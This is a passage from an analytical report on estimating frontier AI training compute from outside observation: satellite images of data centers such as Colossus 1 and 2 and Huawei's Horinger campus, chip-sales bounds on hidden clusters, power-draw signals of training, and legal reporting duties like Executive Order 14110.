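A site's capacity also looks the same from outside whether the site trains one large model or many small ones. In December 2025, Microsoft's data center in Atlanta had enough capacity for 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, according to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Over the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took, it could have completed about 70 such runs, or one run about 70 times as large.

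Training across several sites causes the opposite problem, because a run can then be larger than any one site allows. Ontiveros and colleagues call Google the master of this technique, and other developers may need it soon. Epoch AI calculated in November 2025 that, on current trends, the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100e, while Colossus 2 should have about 1.8 million in early 2027. For runs of that size, developers will have to build still larger sites, as Meta and Microsoft are doing, or link several together.

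To estimate the most compute a training run could use across several sites, an observer has to add up all the computing capacity available to the developer. This was relatively easy for xAI at the end of 2025, because the two Colossus sites held about 554,000 of the 615,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimated the company had, or 90%. All 615,000 could have delivered about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation. But Epoch AI's estimate of the company's total comes largely from the same site observations, so it can't confirm them.

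Even a complete map of Google's data centers would leave wide uncertainty about how much computing power the company devotes to its frontier models. Google divides its chips among cloud customers, products such as search and advertising, and Google DeepMind, which develops those models. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of the company's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and describes parts of this estimate as guesswork.

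### How the ceiling compares with Grok 4

xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus 1, so the same method can be tried on a finished model. The site had 200,000 H100e from February 2025. Using all of them for 100 days at 35% utilisation would give a ceiling of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or 42% of that.

Most of the gap comes from the share of the site used for training. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, which is about 102 days on 100,000 H100s, half of the site's capacity. At the peak rate, those hours would have produced 1.75 × 10^27 operations, so the implied utilisation is about 29%. An observer who assumed that the whole site ran for 100 days at 35% utilisation would have overestimated the run by a factor of 2.4, even though the duration and utilisation were close.

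This is a weak test because Epoch AI based its figures for Grok 4 largely on often vague public statements from xAI, and the 29% may partly reflect Epoch AI's own assumptions. Still, the comparison shows that a compute ceiling can easily be at least twice the compute a training run used, even at a site whose owner was training one of the largest models of its time.

Electricity meter readings would offer another way to estimate the compute used in a run like this. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh, by multiplying the H100-hours by the power of a chip, adding servers and cooling, and assuming that average power was three-quarters of the peak. Someone with meter readings could reverse this calculation to get H100-hours from gigawatt-hours, without having to assume how long the chips ran. They would still need to know the type of chip and how much of the electricity went to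 the run.

The training compute ceiling for the first phase of Colossus 2 is 3.3 times the estimate for Grok 4. But if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a run that finished a year after Grok 4 would take 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the first phase could provide in 100 days at 35% utilisation.

Estimates for newer models tend to use the same formula, so they can't be used to test it. A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. It assumes that each developer used 300 MW of Trainium2 or H100 chips for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The 300 MW is a guess at how much of its 1 to 2 GW each company could spare for one run. With GB200 chips, the same 300 MW would give about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

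## How much observation misses

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

| Why a site is missing | Example | What would help to find it |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlisted, because nobody has researched it yet | An ordinary cloud data center in a business park | More work with the same methods |
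| It is small and looks like many other buildings | A university cluster that uses 0.5 MW | Purchase records or the owner's own statements |
| Its owner is hiding it | A covert state programme | Chip records, whistleblowers, inspections |

The coverage figure is a poor guide to the chance of finding a hidden site, because most owners in the database weren't hiding theirs.

### How Epoch AI estimates its coverage

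Epoch AI compares the capacity it has located with the total in its database of AI chip sales. The located capacity is 46% of that total, which implies about 117 H100e elsewhere for every 100 located, with a confidence interval of 27 to 233. The two totals aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI often uses sales data to work out which chips a site holds.

The 96 sites in the database have 15.1 GW of IT power. At a rough average of 1,000 H100e per megawatt, that is about 15 million H100e, which leaves about 18 million unlocated, or 16 times the capacity of Colossus 2. That much would be hard to hide, so most of it is probably in data centers that Epoch AI has left out or not reached. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and, with some exceptions, includes only those that started operating in 2024 or later, so a hall that a cloud firm filled with H100s in 2023 would usually be missing.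 Epoch AI also warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. At the same rough average, about 350 sites of 50 MW would account for the whole gap.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a much lower figure, stating that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 15% dates from November 2025, when 404 Media quoted it as a share of the computing capacity that chip makers had delivered, not of the number of chips. Epoch AI's database favours recent sites, which tend to have more powerful chips, so its share of all chips is probably lower than its share of computing capacity.

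Most of the rise from 15% to 46% probably comes from growth of the database, since the change of unit doesn't explain it if both figures are shares of computing capacity. The world's computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's estimate, so the capacity in the database must have grown roughly eightfold to triple its share. Some of that growth came from new buildings at sites already listed. The rest shows that coverage depends heavily on how much work researchers have done, and that many unlisted sites could have been found earlier.

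### Data centers that nobody has identified as AI sites

Many of the sites missing from Epoch AI's database may already be on another list, but not labeled as AI sites. Bordelon, writing for Princeton University's library, says a commercial database from 451 Research covers more than 13,000 data centers, but Princeton's users may consult it only for academic research. The Federation of American Scientists says that no comprehensive public database of data center locations exists, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies instead of publishing it.

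*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) addresses this problem with a statistical method called positive-unlabelled learning. The model learns from data centers with public evidence of AI hardware or workloads. It doesn't assume the rest are non-AI, but checks whether their combinations of infrastructure characteristics resemble those of the confirmed sites. The total includes confirmed sites in full and borderline sites in part. This is sensible for estimating a total, but it can't establish what a particular building contains, and the study describes its model as a screen rather than a definitive classifier.

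### One test of detection by size

Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory and study how governments could enforce an international agreement limiting AI development. They estimate the size of the smallest data center that outsiders could find. For satellite images, their estimate is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, and it relies solely on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which tries to recognise data centers in images.

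Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. There were only four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

This is weak evidence for a limit of 10 MW. The largest site missed was 3.2 MW and the sample had none between that and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four sites are also very few, since a classifier that recognised half of all small data centers would miss all four about once in 16 tries.

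The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it is based on. If there were 20, a classifier that misses one large site in seven could still have scored perfectly. They don't report false alarms either. In a search of a million buildings, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 10,000 wrong leads. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, whom they cite, estimated in 2023 that there were only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, though this is probably an undercount.

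Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the reliance on one analysis. They argue that the analysis is enough to show detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that smaller sites are undetectable.

### Why small sites blend in

Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect detection to become harder at around this size.

| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where else the same equipment appears |
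|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW facility can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A facility with 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

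This argument works less well for AI data centers than for the buildings in the table. An observer who searched only for cooling towers would have missed Amazon's standard buildings and Colossus 2, which started with air-cooled chillers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also says that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, whatever their size.

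Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can easily notice a constant load of 10 MW, but many customers other than data centers have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also run around the clock. A data center drawing less than 1 MW could be mistaken for any of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Outside researchers usually can't see individual customers' consumption anyway.

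The limit of 10,000 H100e will also become outdated, because detection depends on power and cooling, not computing capacity. With the overheads used earlier, 10 MW of IT power supports about 6,900 H100s, or enough GB200s to match about 12,000 H100s. Each more efficient generation of chips will let a company fit more computing into a building too small to stand out.

### How large a hidden site could be

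Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide. The risks differ greatly across the range. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 H100e could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days and would take 167 days to reach 10^26, the threshold in the lapsed US executive order. At the same utilisation, 100,000 H100e could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, slightly more than it took to train Grok 4.

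The top of the range is a judgement, because nobody has tested the method on a set of concealed data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers because they can combine images with informants and intercepted communications. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. If those were GB200s, each cluster would have about 12,600 H100e, close to the bottom of Koopmanschap and Barten's range.

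### What chip sales can rule out

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of data centers. Chip records can help even if nobody knows where to look, because a hidden site can't contain more chips than manufacturers have made, minus those whose location is known:

maximum hidden chips = chips made − chips located

Koopmanschap and Barten use a looser version of this bound. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed the other 4.5 million to China (1.12 million) and to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners (3.36 million). Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they present as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

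Such a limit rules out very little. A million GB200s would equal about 2.5 million H100e, more than twice the current estimate for Colossus 2. The case against a hidden site of that size is based on the power, heat and construction it would involve.

Identifying a chip's owner is also much easier than finding the chip. Epoch AI had identified the owners of 78% of the chips when its database of locations covered a far smaller share. The million chips unaccounted for would be the maximum number at secret sites only if none of the known owners had such a site.

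Smuggled chips are also hard to locate, because sales records show the first buyer but not necessarily where the chips end up. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that the Malaysian data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported from Nvidia. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a US think tank, adds up reports from six news outlets to estimate that tens to hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled into China in 2024. One reported order was for $120 million of servers containing 2,400 H100s. These figures come from journalists and are unaudited, but even the low end would fill a site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable. But if buyers spread the chips over many small sites, satellite images would probably not reveal them.

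Governments working together could do much better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to track all AI chips. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in huge data centers and customer records could lead to the rest. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

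A small share could still be a lot of compute. The same comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, more than Colossus 2 has today, although a reply points out that this is before accounting for detection. In the scenario, the two countries reach their agreement in the late 2020s, when the world would have far more chips. The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain. Its estimates also assume access to customer records and cooperation between governments, so they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 46%.

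### Huawei's Horinger campus

Permits are often unavailable outside the United States, so an observer may have to rely almost entirely on images and chip estimates. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Huawei designs and owns the Ascend accelerators at the site and runs its own cloud service, so its chips can reach the campus without appearing as a purchase in another company's accounts.

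Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied high-resolution images of the campus's three zones, which all contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the North zone as unlikely to house powerful AI chips because it has far fewer cooling towers. Four buildings in the other two zones looked complete and had dense cooling equipment. According to Huawei's documents, the campus has servers that the company designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports the conclusion that these buildings are for AI.

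Cottier and Bye estimated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that the four buildings have up to 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's page for the site gives 216 MW for the same buildings because it allows for empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the Horinger New Area, the wider development zone. Huawei's AI buildings could easily be fuller or emptier than that average.

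Three of the buildings are running, with an estimated 170 MW. The evidence is coloured fringes on moving fans, cars parked outside one building and vapour above the cooling towers at another. The fourth building has a rare public record, a local government announcement that reported a completion filing in September 2026. Epoch AI allows three months after that for installing servers, which gives an estimated start on 22 December.

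To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye looked at which chips Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the upper bound is almost four times the lower. The same ratio was 1.75 for OpenAI's whole fleet, whose power capacity the company had disclosed. But the uncertainty doesn't affect the main comparison, because even 141,000 H100e is only about 13% of Colossus 2's capacity.

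Huawei's sales provide a check on the Horinger estimate. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and the Horinger estimate implies that the site had used around 11% of them by August. It would have been suspect if it had required most of Huawei's output. However, the check is too coarse to distinguish 81,000 H100e from 50,000, and it depends on the same sales estimates that Cottier and Bye used to choose the chips.

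About 800,000 910Cs from those sales are not at Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed the Horinger campus, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu. Even if each had as many 910Cs as Horinger, the three sites would account for only about a third of the total. The search is evidence that China had no visible site on the scale of Colossus 2, but it did not locate most of Huawei's chips.

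### Known companies and covert programmes

These gaps matter much less for a company that is openly building data centers. An observer can start from the company's name, announcements and dealings with utilities instead of searching through millions of buildings. The company also needs very large sites to compete. It would have to open 24 sites of 10 MW to match the first phase of Colossus 2, and then connect them to use them for one training run.

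It can still be hard to check that nothing is missing. Epoch AI's chip total for xAI comes largely from observing the two Colossus sites, so if xAI had another large site that nobody had noticed, its chips could be missing from the total as well as the map. Smaller clusters in shared buildings, such as xAI's 12,400 GPUs in Atlanta, are more likely to be missed.

Google's sites are harder to map, but chip data offer a better check on what is missing. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 4.9 million H100e of TPUs and Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. If an observer's map of Google's sites totaled 3 million H100e for the same date, about 1.9 million would be missing, subject to the errors in both estimates.

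A covert programme has no announcements and may have no known owner. A state could also stop its utilities and local officials from publishing anything. Finding no suspicious site would then be fairly good evidence against a covert site as large as Colossus 2, but weak evidence against a cluster of 50,000 H100e. An observer who misses a tenth of SpaceX's chips can still estimate roughly what the company could train, but a covert programme might consist entirely of the one site the observer missed.

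## What physical observation cannot show about AI development

Even a perfect measurement of the building would not show who was using the chips or for what, how capable the model was, or whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities. This limits the last premise in the case for outside observation, that a site's capacity tells us something about AI development. Colossus 1 is a good test of that premise because its use changed completely in 2026 while the building hardly changed.

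### Colossus 1 before and after Anthropic

Satellite images show that by 11 February 2026, cooling towers were doing all the cooling at Colossus 1, and every air-cooled chiller was disconnected or gone. The image from 15 June shows no major change apart from solar panels next to the building. Epoch AI gives the same capacity for both dates, 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100 equivalents.

Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would use all of this capacity. An observer with only the images would have continued to attribute the site to Grok's developer, and so would have misattributed about a fifth of the computing capacity at the two Colossus sites. Epoch AI recorded the new user from Anthropic's announcement, and assumed a start date of 1 June based on Anthropic's statement that it would get access within the month.

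The site had probably changed its use once already. In a post quoted by Willison, Musk wrote that the company had moved its training to Colossus 2 before leasing out Colossus 1. The record of the building does not show when that happened. Willison also asks whether Colossus 1 had been serving the older Grok models that xAI withdrew at less than two weeks' notice. It may also have been partly idle. SpaceX originally wrote in its prospectus that the deal made money from "unused compute capacity", according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). SpaceX changed this to "a portion of the compute capacity" in the amended version.

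SpaceX may have given up Colossus 1 because it was less useful for training than its capacity suggests. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it connected the site to its other data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* says the mixture of chips made the site unusable for training Grok. That claim is too broad, since xAI trained Grok 4 there.

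Mixing chip generations can still waste computing capacity. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips. The Blackwell chips make up 13% of the total but provide 28% of the computing capacity. If a training run limited every chip to the speed of an H100, the site would perform like 230,000 H100s, 17% below its nominal capacity. Engineers can avoid some of this loss by giving the faster chips more work, but outside observers cannot tell how well they have done so.

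### Who uses Colossus 2

Accounts of who uses Colossus 2 conflict. Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* says that Anthropic's deal covers only Colossus 1. But Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* cites a post by Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, saying the company had expanded the deal to Colossus 2. Other sources name different sets of users.

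| Source | Date | Users of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, amended prospectus | June 2026 | SpaceX, to train Grok 5, and Anthropic |
| Epoch AI, short entry | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Epoch AI, full page | August 2026 | Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX |
| Gaffney | September 2026 | SpaceX, to train Grok |
| xAI, court filing | October 2026 | Grok, Claude and Google's Gemini |

The prospectus settles most of this, because SpaceX was legally responsible for its accuracy. Wccftech was therefore wrong about Anthropic, and Epoch AI's short entry and Gaffney's description each leave out a user. The court filing adds Google as a user. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, is a less certain user because the prospectus doesn't specify where its promised computing capacity will be. It may also soon stop being a separate user, since SpaceX has signed a merger agreement with it.

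How the users divide the site is harder to establish. Anthropic's original deal covered about 325,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 accounts for 220,000 to 230,000 of them, which leaves 95,000 to 105,000 at Colossus 2. That is a little under a quarter of the 440,000 or more that SpaceX had planned there by June. Wccftech reports that Google is renting 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month. If those are all at Colossus 2 too, the two customers have rented the equivalent of nearly half the chips in June's expansion plan.

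That estimate is already out of date. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that Anthropic's payments will rise from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The quoted filings don't give the number of chips this covers. Anthropic's original price works out at about $3,850 per GPU per month and Google's at about $8,360. At those prices, the extra $1.85 billion a month could pay for 221,000 to 481,000 more GPUs. The lower figure is more likely if the new chips are recent models, since much of Anthropic's original capacity was older hardware.

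The users could change again next year without any construction. Either company can give 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. The next change may also be harder to follow in company filings. Cape Fear Advisors found that no SpaceX filing between the June prospectus and the end of October named Anthropic. The latest quarterly report refers only to a "Customer B" that provided 34.5% of revenue, and a Bloomberg report identified this customer as Anthropic.

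When a company doesn't rent out its site, there is no rental contract to find. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha data center but marks this as speculative, the lowest of the three confidence grades described in Globaia's *The Build-out*. Google could switch the chips there from search to training a new Gemini model without leaving any record outside the company. The users of the Colossus sites are unusually easy to identify because the owner was selling both shares and computing capacity.

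### Training a model or serving it

According to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*, Brown wrote in May that Anthropic would use the Colossus capacity for inference (running finished models to answer users). This is plausible, since mismatched chips matter less when separate groups of chips answer separate requests. But Brown was describing a plan, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has kept to it.

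Even a perfect measurement of the Colossus 1 building would not show how much of its computing goes into a training run. At the 35% utilisation and 100 days assumed earlier, the whole site could put about 1.7 × 10^27 operations into a run, more than three times the estimate for Grok 4. If Brown's description holds, it contributes nothing to such a run.

Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model produces large numbers of answers and the developer adjusts the model based on how good the answers are. The chips that produce these answers do much the same work as chips that serve customers. So even if a report correctly found that most of a site was running inference, the site could still be helping to train a new model.

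### Classifying workloads by power draw

Electricity use might help distinguish training from serving. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. Each one calculates how its share of the data should change the model, then exchanges results with the others, and the run can't continue until the exchange is complete. The chips use much more power while calculating than while waiting, so the whole cluster's consumption rises and falls, often every few seconds. Saving a copy of the model, or a breakdown that stops the run, can cause a longer drop.

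Serving produces a smoother pattern because requests arrive at different times and go to separate groups of chips, so most of the rises and falls cancel out. The remaining variation tends to follow the users' day, with less demand at night.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained its Llama 3 models, tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their power use at the same time, changing the data center's consumption by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Meta already knew what its chips were doing, so its observation doesn't show that an outsider could identify a training run from a power record.

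A meter can detect the swings only if it takes readings more often than the run takes steps. Suppose a cluster alternates between 100 MW for four seconds and 60 MW for one second. Its hourly average is 92 MW, the same as a cluster serving users at a steady 92 MW. The location of the measurement also matters.

| Measurement | Detail in time | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite or drone image | One moment, days to months apart | Anyone who can pay for it |
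| Output of an on-site power plant | Hourly, where the plant must report it | The public, months later |
| Meter at the grid connection | Seconds or less, with suitable equipment | The utility and sometimes the grid operator |
| Sensors on server racks | Fractions of a second | The owner, or an inspector whom the owner admits |

Outdoor cooling equipment is a poor substitute for a power meter. Water and metal take time to warm up and cool down, so a one-second pause in computing barely changes the heat outside. At Colossus 2, a utility meter would not have helped in spring 2026 either, because the site ran entirely on its own turbines.

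Batteries can hide the pattern from a meter at the edge of the site. Those at Colossus 1 can deliver about 120 MW, so if they respond quickly enough, they could cover a drop in supply or a surge in demand equal to about a third of the site's IT power. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX is already installing 5.9 GWh of batteries at Colossus 2, enough to run 946 MW of computers for about six hours. SpaceX has good reasons to buy them even if it doesn't want secrecy, because sudden swings in power are hard on turbines and the grid. An owner can also have the chips do pointless calculations during pauses, which keeps the load steady and removes the signal even from sensors near the racks.

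Power use is even harder to interpret when a site runs several jobs at once. Musk said in April that seven models were training at Colossus 2. Their power cycles would overlap, and the customers' work would add to the site's total demand. Sensors on separate rows of racks could distinguish the jobs, but a single meter for the whole site probably couldn't.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a more careful use of power sensors. The owner would first declare what its chips had done. Inspectors would use a separate, trusted cluster to check that the declared work was real, for example by repeating parts of it. Power meters would then give an estimate of how much computing the whole site had done. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of that total, the owner would have to explain the other 30%. Checking a declaration is easier than working out an unknown job from its power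 use alone.

The proposal isn't ready to use. The open problems its designers list include predicting how much power a given workload will use on a given cluster, making enclosures tamper-proof, and detecting code written to fool the check. Someone would also have to make and install the sensors. The method requires access inside the site, so open-source observers can't use it.

Sensors inside Colossus 1 might have shown roughly when training there stopped. They probably wouldn't have shown that Anthropic had replaced xAI, because different companies' chatbots produce similar sensor readings when answering questions. An inspector would need customer records or access to the software to find that out.

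### Why capacity is a weak measure of capability

Better algorithms let the same building produce a more capable model. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace continued, Colossus 1 could do in June 2026 what would have taken about 1.4 times its capacity in February (range 1.2 to 1.7). Over a full year, the factor would be about 2.8. The study's data end in 2023, so the current pace could well be different.

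At that pace, a cluster a third of the size needed for a dangerous model this year could be nearly large enough next year, with no visible change.

Developers also differ in how efficiently they use their chips. If the utilisation figures reported for xAI and its competitors are right, a rival could have done the same work with roughly a quarter as many. Baxtel reports that xAI has lost most of its co-founders and dozens of other employees since SpaceX acquired it. Satellite imagery can show a delayed substation but not the loss of experienced researchers, which could affect the next Grok model just as much.

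The Colossus sites suggest that capacity is a poor way to rank developers. SpaceX says it believes it owns the largest AI training clusters on Earth, yet it rents much of that capacity to Anthropic, whose Claude models were reportedly gaining subscribers while use of Grok declined. Popularity isn't the same as capability, but a ranking by the size of self-built data centers would have put SpaceX ahead of Anthropic, which owned almost none.

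Capacity is still some evidence of who can compete. Gaffney reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer described Grok in a sworn declaration as one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The declaration was part of the government's effort to keep the turbines running, so the government had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Even so, xAI was a young company that got into this group largely by building very large clusters very quickly. Anyone who had followed its construction sites could have expected it to become a serious competitor, but could not have known how good its models would be.

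Computing used for inference can also raise capability. As SpaceX notes, reasoning models give better answers with more time and computing to work on a problem. A developer with spare chips could get better results from a model it had already trained, so it would be a mistake to ignore a site because it only runs inference.

Knowing a model's training compute also does not settle how dangerous it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that even if inspectors could prove that a model's training used fewer operations than a set limit, someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the actual risk.

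### Unreleased models and safety tests

Developers can finish a model months before the public can use it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For those seven months, only the company and a few partners and testers had access to its most capable model. Photographs of the data center would not have shown when training ended or when the model was released.

Outside observers know about the models now in progress at Colossus 2 only because the company has talked about them. Without such statements, an observer who knew that a large cluster had been busy for five months couldn't tell whether the result was a new product, a failed experiment or a model the company had kept for its own researchers.

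Observers also can't identify internal use from the amount of computing. A few thousand employees would normally need far fewer chips than millions of customers, but a company could run enough AI agents on its own research to occupy as much of a data center as a popular chatbot. Only the company's logs record who sends the requests.

Safety testing is even harder to observe. Testing a finished model usually takes much less computing than training it, so an observer could not pick out the power used for tests from the rest of the site's demand. Skipping the tests would save a company time and staff but hardly change its electricity use. A campus could look the same whether outside experts had tested its model for months or nobody had tested it at all.

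Even the owner of the building had to ask Anthropic's staff about safety. Musk wrote that before agreeing to the lease, he had spent a lot of time with senior staff to understand how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and that he "was impressed" (Willison quotes the post). This was an informal judgement by someone about to earn billions of dollars from the deal, so it's weak evidence about Claude, but it illustrates that evidence about safety comes from the developer rather than the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise says inspectors would have to verify safety test results separately, by examining the models themselves. It also proposes whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff.

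### Heim and Pilz's objection to satellite images

Some sceptics doubt that satellite images can measure even the hardware. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and the power they use are all hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists, which summarises their argument, agrees that satellite images can't show GPUs, but says they are still valuable for confirming what a company has built, following construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

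For large campuses with countable cooling units, later results have largely answered Heim and Pilz's objection about power. The best evidence comes from Colossus 2, where estimates based on chiller counts came within about 16% of the figures SpaceX later disclosed. The objection still holds for buildings without visible cooling units, such as Amazon's, and for equipment that observers misidentify, as at Microsoft's Fairwater.

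Heim and Pilz were right that physical observation can't show which types of chips a data center uses, and this is still the case. Even an image that showed where the racks would stand couldn't show which chips would go in them. The estimates for both Colossus sites rely on what Musk and SpaceX said about the hardware.

Images can help an observer estimate the number of chips in a data center, but they can't establish it on their own. The estimate depends on the data center's power and the model of chip. An observer who knows both can get close, but assuming the wrong chip could have made the count for Colossus 2's first phase almost 50% too high.

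Part of the apparent disagreement between the two sides arises because they have different tasks in mind. Heim and Pilz asked whether images can track where computing power is spreading, which requires finding unannounced sites and knowing what is in them. The Federation mostly asked whether images can test a company's claims about a site whose location is public, and it agrees that images are poorly suited to finding unknown sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Heim later co-wrote, is consistent with his earlier view. It lists satellite images among the less robust mechanisms that could supplement its six main ones.

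## Legal duties to report large computing clusters

A law could require the owner of a data center to report which chips are inside, how busy they are and who uses them, so that officials would not have to infer these facts from outside. The United States began to create such a duty in 2023 and abandoned it in January 2025. The European Union requires data centers to report their energy use and AI developers to document their training runs, but neither rule requires a company to report how many accelerators it has.

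### What a law could make reportable

| Object | What a report could reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A building | Location, owner, power capacity, opening date | Which chips are inside |
| A cluster | Location and total computing rate of the linked chips | What the chips are doing |
| A chip purchase | Number and model of the chips, and their first owner | Where the chips are now |
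| A training run | Who is training a model, and with how much computing | How much capacity goes to other work |
| Annual energy use | How heavily a site ran over the year | Whether it was training models or serving users |

Most of these reports would not have shown that the user of Colossus 1 changed in 2026. A report on training runs might have shown that SpaceX had stopped training there, if it named the site, but only a report that had to name the site's users would have shown directly that Anthropic had started using it.

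Whether a duty applies to clusters or purchases also affects how easily a company could stay below the threshold. Suppose a company buys 60,000 H100s and puts 10,000 in each of six unconnected buildings. A duty to report clusters of more than 50,000 H100s would cover none of the buildings, while a duty to report large purchases would cover all 60,000 chips. But the purchase report would become misleading if the company later moved or sold the chips.

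### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered both clusters and training runs. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious security risk. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

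Until the department set its own technical conditions, a cluster was reportable if it met three:

- Its machines stood together in a single data center.
- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them, directly or through other machines in the cluster.
- It had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The duty applied to whoever possessed the machines, so a company could not avoid it by building its own data center. At Colossus 1, SpaceX would have had to report the cluster both before and after it leased the site to Anthropic.

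The order also told the department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model on their machines. The rule was a narrow version of the checkpoint that Heim and colleagues later proposed. The rule would not have applied to SpaceX's lease, because the customer, Anthropic, is an American company.

The Commerce Department started collecting information with a mandatory survey in January 2024, which it sent to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system, published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have followed these steps:

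1. Each quarter, a company emails the department if it has a reportable cluster or training run under way, or plans one within six months.
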